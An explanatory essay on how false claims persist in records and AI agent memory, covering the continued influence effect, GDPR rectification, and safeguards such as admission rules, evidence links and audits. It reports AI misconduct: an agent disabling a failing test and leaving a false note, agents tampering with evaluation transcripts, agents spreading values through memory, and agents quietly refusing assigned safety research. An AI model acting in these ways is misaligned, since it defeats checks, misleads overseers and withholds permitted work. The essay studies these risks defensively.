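People can know that a claim was withdrawn and still reason from it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a well-known experiment by Johnson and Seifert, described in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, participants read a news report that blamed a warehouse fire on carelessly stored materials but later withdrew this explanation. Participants acknowledged the withdrawal, but still relied on the explanation when they answered questions about the fire. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect can persist even when people have been warned about it.

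False claims survive correction for two main proposed reasons, and both could be right. One is that the false claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. The other is that people build a mental picture of an event and don't fully revise it. If a correction removes the cause of the event, it leaves a gap in the picture, so people keep the old cause. Giving them another cause fills the gap and weakens the false claim's influence, but often doesn't eliminate it.

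*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the second explanation on 435 people. The study used a report in which a waterworks shut down because of dead fish in a river, and a source blamed a company for dumping chemicals. A second source then cleared the company. Each source was either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger. Participants answered questions about their view of the event after the accusation and again after the retraction, and rated statements about it 45 minutes later.

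The retraction lowered agreement with the accusation on every question. It worked better when it came from a credible source, and the accusation lasted longer when its source was credible. Neither effect appeared when participants learned who the source was only after reading the statement. If the same holds for AI-written records, telling the purchasing manager in July that an unreliable agent wrote the entry would come too late to do much good. Hey and colleagues didn't test AI sources, however, and some of their other results didn't fit the explanation.

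The manager might also have used the false entry to explain other things, such as a late foam delivery in June. A message with only "the certificate entry was wrong" would leave that delay unexplained. A better message would add that the supplier renewed the certificate in April and that the delivery was late because a lorry broke down. However, *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence that withdrawn claims keep shaping people's impressions of a person, possibly because a single accusation often has little connection with anything else they know about that person.

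People can also resist a correction outright, and so can agents, as those in AI Village did over their contact list.

### What a right to rectification requires

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected and, in some cases, incomplete data completed. The United Kingdom has kept the same article in its own version of the law. A patient or somebody with a social work file can use this right, but the foam supplier couldn't use it to correct a claim about a company.

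The right mainly concerns facts. Under UK law, data is inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". According to guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, an organisation that receives a request must consider the person's arguments and evidence, take reasonable steps to check the data, and normally reply within a month. If it corrects something, it must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This covers part of the third task, since other organisations that hold the false text are told about the correction.

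Opinions are harder to challenge. Suppose a council social worker writes "Mr Hall doesn't recognise how much he drinks" in a note, and Mr Hall disagrees. If the note makes clear whose opinion this is, the ICO considers it difficult to call the note inaccurate. The council generally doesn't have to delete the sentence or adopt Mr Hall's view. A diagnosis that later proves wrong can also stay in a medical file as an accurate record of what the doctor thought, as long as the file clearly includes the later finding. The law firm Nelsons' *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records* reports a case in which a judge confirmed that the ICO can require a hospital to fix a wrong date of birth but not to change a medical opinion.

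When organisations refuse a correction request, they can still record the disagreement, and the ICO recommends this as good practice. Gloucestershire County Council adds the person's view to the social care record so that later decision-makers can read both. Cumbria Police help people write a statement that is kept beside the disputed data. Later readers then know that the claim is contested, but the original wording remains and may still influence them.

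The position changes if the opinion rests on a false fact. Suppose an AI tool wrote that Mr Hall drinks four bottles of wine a week when he had said four glasses. Because the number is a fact, he can ask the council to correct it. If the council fails to do so and the ICO takes enforcement action, it can also order the council to correct or erase opinions that appear to be based on the wrong number, according to the UK's Data Protection Act as reproduced by Better Regulation. This resembles what Doyle's program does, but somebody still has to work out which opinions depended on the number.

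AI drafting also makes it harder to tell whose opinion a sentence expresses. If the model added the remark about Mr Hall's drinking and the social worker never thought it, the note arguably contains a factual error, because it misreports the social worker's opinion. But if the social worker signed the draft after a quick look, the council can reasonably treat the opinion as the social worker's own. Mr Hall's best evidence would be the recording of the visit or the unedited draft, if the council has kept either.

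## Can records turn an AI's occasional misconduct into lasting harm?

The lapsed certificate got into the furniture maker's wiki through an honest mistake, but an AI can also write something false because it is misbehaving. In another invented case, a coding agent can't get a test of an online shop's currency conversion to pass, so it switches the test off and writes in the project notes, "The currency test is faulty and can be skipped." It behaves well for the next hundred sessions, but in each one it reads the notes and skips the test. Months later the shop finds that it has been overcharging its foreign customers, an error the test would have caught.

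Researchers call an AI misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers or users did not intend. The kind of misalignment that worries them most is scheming, in which an AI pursues such aims covertly and hides them from the people overseeing it. The coding agent had an unintended aim for a few minutes at most. The argument that this can be enough for lasting harm has four premises:

1. An AI misbehaves in some contexts and behaves well in the rest.
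2. Some of the bad episodes leave text behind.
3. People or agents later act on that text.
4. The good episodes don't reliably undo it.

If all four hold, an AI can do lasting harm without consistently pursuing any aim. That would weaken a common reason for thinking AI models are low-risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk from one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low, partly because the company found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic accepts that the model may misbehave in particular contexts, but sees no reason to expect this misbehaviour to be consistent or strategic. The argument about records applies even if Anthropic is right on both points.

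### How well each premise holds

Few researchers would dispute that models misbehave in some situations but not others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud or mislabelled material. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored its instructions in order to get round a technical obstacle, much as the coding agent did.

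Serious misconduct by an AI can be rare and still matter, depending on the records it leaves behind. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about serious misconduct, or attempts to make it harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of the model's responses. That is fewer than two in a million, though it includes only the cases the monitoring caught.

Most acts of misconduct probably leave nothing that anybody will read again. Records can also expose misconduct, not just prolong it. *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a post about how misalignment might carry over between sessions, points out that it has to pass through visible material such as memory files and summaries, which people may be able to monitor. This is a good objection where the text looks odd, but a false note such as "The currency test is faulty and can be skipped" looks like thousands of true ones, and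 a monitor would have to examine the test itself to discover the error.

Later readers may also ignore the text or know that it is wrong. In the *MemDoctor* test, planted errors did far less harm when another memory entry gave the right value, so the third premise holds best for facts that few records cover. Misconduct may well produce false entries about such facts. Only the coding agent had investigated the currency test, so its note was the only one about it.

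The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because honest sessions leave lasting text too. An agent that behaves well in 999 sessions out of 1,000 writes nearly all of the record in good faith, and a correction can last as long as the false note it corrects. If the correction also explains what went wrong, it may stop a later agent from making the same claim.

But an honest session corrects the note only if it deals with the same subject, doubts the note and has the evidence to settle the matter. An honest agent that trusts the note will skip the test and may repeat the claim elsewhere. Corrections also often miss the copies. What matters is how fast they come. If misconduct adds $a$ false entries a week and each one has a chance $c$ of being put right in any week, the number of false entries in the store levels off at about

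$$\frac{a}{c}.$$

If one false entry is added each week and each has a 50% chance of being corrected in any given week, there will be about two at any time; with a 5% chance, there will be about 20. If nobody ever checks some kinds of entry, their chance of correction, $c$, is zero and the number keeps growing. Even false entries that are eventually corrected can do lasting harm, because customers may have paid the wrong price for months before anyone fixes the note.

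### False statements and bad dispositions

The argument has two versions. In the first, a false or slanted statement can misinform a reader whose aims are good, as the note about the currency test did. In the second, the text can change how the reader behaves. If the agent had written, "When a test gets in the way, switch it off and don't mention it," later sessions that followed this advice would be misbehaving themselves.

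The version about false statements has better support, because a deliberate false statement spreads in the same way as an innocent error, and the experiments on planted errors bear on it directly. A reader can't tell from the note whether its author was careless or dishonest. Dishonest errors differ in where they fall, because an agent that is covering something up will write false statements about that thing, and may word them to get past a check.

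Text that spreads a disposition could do more damage, since each new session might misbehave in ways that nobody wrote down. But this version fits the argument's conclusion less well, because it starts from occasional misconduct and can end with an AI that pursues a bad aim in most of its sessions. It describes how an AI could acquire a consistent aim after its release.

### Do random errors cancel out?

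If misconduct is occasional and has no steady direction, one might hope that its effects cancel out. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model fails identically every time, to 1, where its failures have no consistent direction.

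Two models that each get 20% of their answers wrong can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one model always fails the same fifth of the questions and always gets the rest right, so all of its error is bias. The other has a 20% chance of failing any question on any attempt. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the second model's squared bias on each question is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and its variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so 80% of its error is variance.

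Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance, even across attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and, if anything, reversed. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

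*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a rock is perfectly coherent by that paper's measure, and that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A reply on behalf of the paper's team agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

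The share of a model's error that comes from variance is the useful measure for records, since it concerns whether the model would write the same false entry again. But a high share can't show that the misconduct was aimless. If a model schemes in one session out of 100 and behaves well in the others, 99% of its error counts as variance, even though it had an aim in the session where it schemed.

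When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of one OpenAI model's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They add that an agent acting in the world can seldom do this, because it usually can't reset the situation and try again.

Writing an answer down causes a similar problem. Suppose nine agents need to know whether the currency test is faulty, and an agent that investigates gets this wrong 20% of the time. If all nine investigate independently and take a vote, the majority is wrong in about 2% of cases:

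$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{9-k} \approx 0.02.$$

If one agent investigates and the other eight read its note, all nine are wrong in 20% of cases. The first agent's error is random, but every later reader repeats it, as if the model had a bias. A store could preserve the benefit of averaging by keeping several independent findings on each question, but records are mainly meant to save later readers from investigating again.

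Some written errors cancel out. If an agent enters amounts in a ledger too high as often as too low, the yearly total may be nearly right. Errors in separate decisions don't cancel out, because wrongly keeping one supplier doesn't make up for wrongly dropping another. A slant doesn't cancel out either, because it pushes every summary in the same direction.

### One corrupt entry in a thousand

Even a low rate of false or slanted entries can affect many decisions if each decision draws on a lot of text. Suppose that 1 entry in 1,000 is corrupt and that a decision rests on 200 entries. If the entries are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is

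$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18,$$

or about 18%. The share of wrong decisions would be lower, because a corrupt entry may be trivial or another record may contradict it.

Entries in real records aren't independent. An agent can write several of them in a single bad session, and other agents may copy them. The same model is likely to misbehave again when it meets the same kind of obstacle. Using different models may offer less protection than hoped. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of more capable models increasingly coincide.

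This clustering can greatly raise or lower the figure. Suppose the 200 entries come from 20 sessions that wrote ten each, and that a session's entries are either all corrupt or all sound. The chance of meeting a corrupt entry then falls to $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or 2%. But a reader who meets one meets ten that agree with each other, which are much harder to doubt than a single odd one. Misconduct may instead be concentrated in the subject of the decision. If 1 in 100 entries on that subject is corrupt, and the entries are otherwise independent, the chance rises to 87%.

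In July 2026, a group of AI agents came to agree on a false belief in this way. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work on an evaluation in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), drawing on the published investigations, reports that the agents expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts of their work and check that they had solved the task legitimately. There was a scorer, but it made no such check.

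The agents got the idea from a document about the evaluation and then from one another. One asserted it and another agreed, though neither had seen such a check happen. Agents did discover some true things about the scorer, but none that supported this claim. In Simon's words, "the agreement grew without the evidence growing." Some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could verify who wrote them, but this couldn't show whether the messages were true.

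The false belief also encouraged misconduct. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the investigators found successful changes in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Because the belief came before the misconduct, shared text may also create more situations in which an AI misbehaves.

Simon had no access to the full transcripts, and the investigators caution that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated. The agents also mostly didn't persist from one episode to the next, so we can't tell from this case how long such a belief would last in a permanent store.

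### Can stored text spread a disposition?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has made the most detailed case that records could turn an AI's occasional misconduct into lasting harm. Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. The AI usually does nothing of consequence about this, but occasionally it writes a note in its long-term memory to make later sessions care more about the issue. Over many sessions, the concern could become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the developer.

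Mallen expects this mainly because of a selection effect. An AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later sessions, since they can help achieve it, while an AI that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. Notes meant to shape later sessions would therefore come disproportionately from sessions with far-reaching aims, many of which Mallen considers dangerous. Tests before release could miss the problem because the disposition to pursue such aims would be rare then, and testers can't easily reproduce months of accumulated memory.

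The post calls the risk "currently speculative". Mallen knew of no clear example, and couldn't say whether such values would spread through a memory store, shared documents or further training.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes the spread of misalignment after release as the most plausible way an AI could soon come to work consistently against its developers. An AI that was misaligned from the start would have to hide this through most of its testing, but one that changes later would not. The post still considers the outcome "quite unlikely right now" because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It says that misalignment could already spread through text that many sessions read, but that spread through continuous training or through memory stored as numbers is speculative.

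A stored belief could also change an AI's conduct without changing its values. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an AI that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people and stores that conclusion, it will apply the same values very differently in later sessions. Herd mentions, as early signs, reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but calls them noisy and had not checked them. Herd also suggests that researchers could test the idea immediately with simple agents. Tallam's experiment with the brisk agent was a small step towards such a test, though it measured a style of advice rather than values.

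Redwood's 2026 post cites one real case. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode supports the theory only in part, because it seems to have begun with instructions from people. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked it to a new instruction not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed old instructions that an update had accidentally restored. xAI said one of these told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post, which led it to echo hateful messages earlier in the thread. The update was live for 16 hours.

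A related incident about a week later comes closer to what Redwood describes. According to xAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a newer version called Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. It found the meme about the earlier posts and could take "MechaHitler" as its name. One version's output had become public text, which then shaped how a later version described itself. However, the later version picked up a name rather than an aim, and nothing suggests that Grok was trying to pass it on. xAI responded with another piece of lasting text, adding lines to Grok's instructions against trusting outside sources about its own identity.

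Some chatbot personas seem to have spread from one chat to another through their users. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) cites Adele Lopez's account of personas that persuade users to bring them up in other chats and to post text online that recreates them. Agents with a shared memory wouldn't need people to carry the text between chats.

In another case from 2026, agents did pass a disposition to each other through a shared notebook. They were doing safety research, looking for new ways to draw misbehaviour out of models. One agent recognised that the research was legitimate but was uneasy about it, so it decided only to refine existing methods and recorded this decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same. This appears to be the incident that Zvi Mowshowitz lists as "Refusing To Find Innovative Misalignment Techniques" in *Anthropic Risk Report*,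 a commentary on the company's August 2026 report. Although this reluctance is far from a wish for power, the agents still departed from their assigned task without telling anyone.

The best objection to this idea is that people can read the records and notice problems. Anthropic argues in its *Alignment Risk Update* that a session of Mythos Preview could reach other sessions mainly through code, internal messages and similar channels, which automated monitors or employees see. If a text that caused misalignment reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. Early attempts would also probably fail in ways people could notice. In the notebook case, somebody did find the problem by reading the notebook, but only after three days, because the automated scores had looked normal throughout.

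Redwood's 2026 post largely accepts this reasoning for Mythos Preview, but expects it to fail soon, as models get better at making and hiding long plans and become able to alter memory files or instructions covertly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when something in its context makes one copy of a model misaligned, other copies are likely to follow. But it cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate.

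*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also describes text as safer than changes to a model's parameters, because people can read a file and delete it. But it suggests that text may be more dangerous in one way, since an agent whose acquired character is all in a few files could copy them and start another agent like itself without stealing the model.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the idea that an AI could drift into misalignment as its memory or parameters change, even if developers keep correcting it. In this scenario, developers fix the agents they catch, but some of these drift again. Agents whose misalignment goes undetected stay misaligned, so their share could grow over time.

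In a simulation of 10,000 agents, the drift was surprisingly slow. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds reduced the share of well-behaved agents by about the same amount, because the checks weeded out the agents that drifted fastest. When fewer of the starting agents were slow to drift, more misalignment built up before the checks slowed the drift. Clymer and colleagues think the idea is probably false for current agents, which don't seem to drift this way in practice, but could still apply to more powerful ones. Their own small experiment was inconclusive. One model barely changed, and the other became more misaligned and then less so.

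## Which record-keeping practices reduce the damage?

Most safeguards against false entries work the same way whether the author was careless or dishonest. Keeping a false claim out of a record is easier than finding everything that people and agents later derive from it, so the earliest safeguard is a rule about what an agent may store.

### Rules for what agents may store

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, published in September 2026, compares several such rules. In each test, six agents worked for six rounds on an invented scenario. They read their own sources and a shared memory, then proposed claims. The rule decided which claims entered the memory. At the end, a separate reader that saw only the shared memory answered a question. The researchers ran 100 tests with each of four models. The table shows the percentage of false and true claims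 that each rule admitted when Claude Opus 5 ran the agents.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 |
| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 67.2 | 52.9 |
| A model judges it acceptable | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| Two independent sources support it | 25.0 | 10.8 |
| A current official source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 12.0 | 34.8 |

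Only the official-source rule accepted true claims at a much higher rate than false ones, and it lost that advantage with Llama agents. Across the four models, the reader gave the false answer in 6–9% of tests under this rule, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that left the reader enough material to answer. However, the official-source rule also kept out 52–87% of true claims.

The rule also depends on somebody labelling the sources correctly. When the researchers reworded a false claim from the web and labelled the copy as a document from an official register, the reader repeated the claim in 70% of tests. The rule would not have helped the furniture maker either, because its false entry about the foam supplier was based on a genuine but outdated certificate.

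Better detection of copies would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the two-source rule perfect information about which sources had copied which, it rejected every copy. But when a second source made the same false claim independently, the rule still admitted the claim 95% of the time.

The damage depends heavily on which claims get past the rule. When the memory held one false claim and no competing true claim, the reader repeated the false one in 97–99% of tests. When a true claim was also present, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of tests, although this rose to 42% when there were three or more false claims alongside the true one.

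A simpler rule is a checklist that an agent must complete before saving a page. The checklist in Saboia Moreira and Sweet's wiki template requires every number to come from a program's output rather than an estimate, and requires agents to file negative results truthfully. Saboia Moreira and Sweet don't measure how many errors the checklist prevents.

### Keeping the evidence within reach

Since no rule keeps out every false claim, later readers need a way to check the records. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests WikiTrace, a memory system that links every stored lesson to its evidence. After each task, a model summarises why the attempt succeeded or failed and draws up to three lessons from it. Each lesson links to that summary and to the complete log of the attempt, which the system never changes.

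An agent starting a new task receives all the lessons, with instructions to open the linked material when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the log of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the incorrect lesson and failed.

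The study covered eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. The last column below shows how often an agent failed a task it had solved in most earlier runs without memory.

| What the agent had | Average score | Failures on tasks it usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

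Even the agent without memory failed some tasks that it usually solved, because agents vary from run to run. Links reduced the failures further but cost 17% more per task than lessons alone. They also halved the failures that an AI judge attributed to a wrong lesson or to one applied in the wrong situation, from 26 to 13.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to access to the logs, but only the agent with links was told to check, and that instruction may have helped by itself. In three of the benchmarks, the agent with links scored higher even in runs where it never opened any linked material. It reported using 19–28% fewer lessons in those runs, so it may simply have become more selective about which lessons to use.

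A link also helps only if the agent follows it. The agent opened linked material in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, so a wrong lesson that looked plausible could easily go unchecked. Because WikiTrace puts every lesson into the agent's context, a large memory would need a way to select lessons first.

### Tracing a single claim

Organisations that want to record where a text came from can use PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV describes entities (such as files or wiki pages), the activities that produced them, and the agents responsible, which can be people or software. A PROV record for the furniture maker could show that an AI agent searched the certificate folder in June and wrote the wiki entry.

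Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) object in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that such a record explains how a text was made but not why its claims should be believed. They want each claim linked to the passage that supports it and to any evidence against it. These links also need checking, since a study they cite found that the accuracy of AI research agents' citations ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on the system.

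Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, proposes recording how reliable each handler of a claim is as well. The idea comes from Islamic scholarship on hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that passed from one narrator to the next. Scholars kept each report together with its chain of narrators, and graded every narrator for integrity and precision. In Raja's version, a narrator can be a book, a program, an AI model or a person. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the grades of the narrators in a chain, the chain's grade is basically that of the worst one:

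$$G = \min(g_1, \dots, g_n).$$

A chain of narrators with a missing step counts as weak even if all the known narrators are reliable. Several independent chains can raise a claim's grade. A separate check compares the claim with what the wiki already contains, because reliable narrators can still pass on a mistake.

Raja illustrates this with a claim from a physics textbook, that a photon (a particle of light) has momentum $p = h/\lambda$, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $\lambda$ the light's wavelength. Its full chain looks like this:

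| Step | Narrator | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | *University Physics*, volume 3, from the publisher OpenStax | Trusted |
| Extracting the text | A PDF-reading program, version 1.2 | Reliable |
| Analysing the text | An AI model | None yet, because of a recent update |
| Writing the wiki page | The same AI model | None yet |

The chain is complete but gets only a middle grade because two of its steps are ungraded. The wiki also has a page that gives momentum as $p = mv$, mass times velocity, with no mention of where that formula applies. The system therefore withholds the new claim and sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees that $p = mv$ is right in classical physics and the other formula is right in quantum physics, and adds this to both pages. The system then uses the reviewer's decision as evidence when it grades the model.

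Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks after deliberately corrupting some of them. It served no corrupted claims, but in the main comparison it served only 4.8% of all claims, mainly because the content check was inconclusive on most ordinary prose. A wiki that withholds 95% of its contents is hardly usable. The test also used a simulated reviewer that never made a mistake.

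The system also failed to grade the worst of its four narrators, a program that corrupted 18% of the claims it handled, though it graded the other three correctly. Raja attributes this to the program appearing too rarely in the grading data. That is puzzling, because the test assigned programs to claims at random with equal odds. Whatever the cause, a missing grade does not show that a narrator is safe.

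### Labels of origin

Few offices will grade everyone who handles a sentence, but they can label the texts that an AI wrote. Several public archives and governments now ask for this:

- NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping*, for public offices in New South Wales, requires the details stored with a record to include the fact that AI generated it, the software, and the prompts, inputs or algorithms behind it.
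- National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* covers text that staff accept as final without review. Its example is an AI transcript, whose title or notes should show that AI generated it and that the content is unconfirmed.
- State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) recommends a warning to users on documents made with AI. It also advises agencies not to circulate automated notes as the minutes of a meeting until a person has checked them.

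By contrast, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an August 2026 memo from the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), has no labelling requirement. Under the memo, an AI-written meeting summary is likely to be a federal record once staff circulate it or use it as the official account. How long an agency must keep a document depends on the kind of document, and NARA calls the use of AI "secondary".

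None of these bodies offers evidence that labels change what readers do. Kwon's experiments with agents suggest caution, since the label "unverified" made some models more careful but had no effect on others. A plain "AI-generated" label will also become less useful as AI writes more of the record, because a label on nine pages in ten would hardly help a reader decide which ones to check.

The Australian label "unconfirmed" is more helpful because it separates reviewed text from unreviewed text. But someone has to update it after a review, and a reviewer can sign off quickly and remove the warning without much checking. Labels can also get lost when an agent copies a sentence into another document. Storing the label with each claim, instead of once per page, would make that less likely.

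Adding these details by hand takes time, and few agencies seem to have automated it. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that in a late-2025 survey of 175 Australian Government agencies, 87% used AI but only 8% used it to create metadata, the descriptive details stored with a record. The survey figures don't show how many agencies label AI-written records.

### How an audit cut 20 answers to 14

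The audit that Saboia Moreira and Sweet describe shows why keeping detailed results matters. Two researchers were building a program that reads companies' websites and answers questions about them. Their wiki recorded two experiments, each on a different manufacturer, in which the program answered 20 out of 20 questions.

One researcher then tested a new version of the program and noticed that an answer gave its source as "Prior knowledge" of the company. The model had filled a gap from its training instead of reading the site. The researcher began to doubt the earlier results and found that the program had counted every response as an answer, so its total of 20 included honest hedges such as "not visible on this page".

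The wiki had kept the response to each question, so the researcher could search the old results for such phrases without repeating the experiments. Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other were based on evidence. The researcher corrected the program in four places and reran both experiments, and each produced 18 evidence-based answers. The faulty count had also made the program stop reading too early. Once corrected, it extracted 54 concepts from one site instead of 16.

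The sequence took three days, but it began with a lucky observation. A search for hedging phrases also can't find wrong answers that the model states confidently. This is a single case from a two-person project, so it can't show how often audits find errors or how much work they take on a large wiki.

The old figure of 20 remains in the wiki, so an agent may find the old page and miss the corrections. In another project, Saboia Moreira and Sweet dealt with this by adding a note to the outdated page that pointed to its successor. Any wiki that keeps old claims probably needs such notes.

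### Turning mistakes into rules

An audit corrects past mistakes, but the model may go on making the same ones. Ming and colleagues gave their wiki an "Error Book", a file that turns recurring mistakes into instructions. It works in five steps:

1. After each batch of new pages, a program looks for broken links and similar faults, and a model checks statements against their sources and against other pages.
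2. The system identifies a likely cause, such as reading too much into a passage.
3. It writes a rule against the mistake, for example that the model must not add a fact about a person unless the cited source supports it.
4. It includes the rule in the instructions for writing later pages.
5. Every ten batches, it rechecks the affected pages and closes the case if the error has gone.

The system also repairs existing pages. Without the Error Book, scores on three sets of questions fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100. Ming and colleagues removed the rules and the repairs together, so it's unclear which helped. They also measured the quality of answers, not the share of false statements on the pages. Broken links made up 29–64% of the detected errors, depending on the collection, so much of the gain may have come from making pages easier to find.

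They don't give a separate cost for the Error Book. Only its open cases supply instructions, so closing a case removes its rule and the mistake could come back. Each rule is also stored guidance written by a model, and a bad one could spoil many pages. Faulty guidance similarly lowered success in Wang and colleagues' tests, where discarding guidance after each task worked better than keeping it.

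### Can a model audit a copy of itself?

The Error Book relies on a model to check statements that a model wrote, and many firms will want to automate their audits in the same way. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* tests this most directly, using the same model to propose claims and to judge them. Qwen admitted every claim from other copies of Qwen, whether true or false. Claude Opus 5 was stricter, but it admitted a slightly larger share of false claims than of true ones.

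Shared blind spots may not be the main reason. With Claude Opus 5, every false claim came with a supporting source, so even an unrelated judge would have had trouble rejecting it on the evidence provided. Rasheed and colleagues describe the same weakness in AI research systems, where a reviewing agent often receives only the evidence that the writing agent collected. The reviewer can confirm that the text matches that evidence but can't detect that the evidence is bad or incomplete.

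A stronger model doesn't necessarily judge claims more accurately either. On 400 other cases, drawn mainly from public datasets, Claude Opus 5 wrongly admitted 7.7% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23–29% for the three smaller models. This was mostly because it was more cautious. It held back more than half of all claims, which gave it the lowest overall accuracy, at 41%.

A copy of the model that wrote a record can usefully check it when it has the original evidence. In the WikiTrace study, one DeepSeek model both wrote the lessons and used them later. In three of the benchmarks, the agent revised a lesson in about a quarter of the runs in which it opened linked material, and in those runs it outscored the agent without links by 8.7 points. The agent chose when to open the links, so some of that lead may have other causes. Still, the result suggests that a model can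 catch its own earlier mistakes by checking its lessons against a log.

A reasonable policy is to let a copy of the agent that wrote a record check its statements against their sources, but not to count the copy's agreement as independent confirmation. Raja's system follows the second part of this policy, since it does not treat two chains as independent if they use models from the same family. A copy is also poorly suited to investigating suspected misconduct, because whatever led the first agent to falsify an entry might lead its copy to overlook the falsification.

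### What a human reviewer has to see

A person can't judge a claim from the sentence alone. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring how many claims have links to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort a check takes. Effort matters because a reviewer who needs 20 minutes to check each sentence will soon stop.

For the furniture maker's false entry, a reviewer would need roughly the following details:

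| What to show | The entry about the foam supplier |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | The supplier's certificate has lapsed |
| The evidence for it | The old certificate, valid until 31 May |
| Where the writer looked | The certificate folder, but not staff inboxes |
| Evidence against it | None found |
| Who wrote it, and when | An AI agent, in June |
| Who has checked it | Nobody |

A reviewer who saw only the claim and the old certificate would probably approve the entry, because the certificate really had expired. The reviewer needs the third row to catch the error, because it gives them a reason to ask whether a renewal arrived by email. Recording where an agent searched takes little effort, but a link to the supporting passage doesn't include this information. Any claim that something is missing, late or undecided should therefore come with a record of where the agent searched.

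### Rebuilding from the original sources

When a wiki contains too many errors to correct one by one, its owner can delete the AI-written pages and have a model rewrite them from the sources, as Karpathy's design allows. This removes false claims that exist only in the pages, including copies that a search would miss.

Nobody seems to have measured how much more accurate a wiki becomes after a rebuild, but there is some evidence that returning to the sources recovers lost detail. Ming and colleagues compared their wiki with HippoRAG 2, a system that searches the original articles, on questions about Chinese prose writers. When the answer was in a single document, HippoRAG 2 scored 78.3 and the wiki 76.0. Ming and colleagues attribute the gap to small details that the wiki sometimes left out. On questions that drew on four or more documents, the wiki scored 55.4 and HippoRAG 2 46.5. A firm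 could therefore use its wiki for overviews and have agents open the originals for exact figures or wording.

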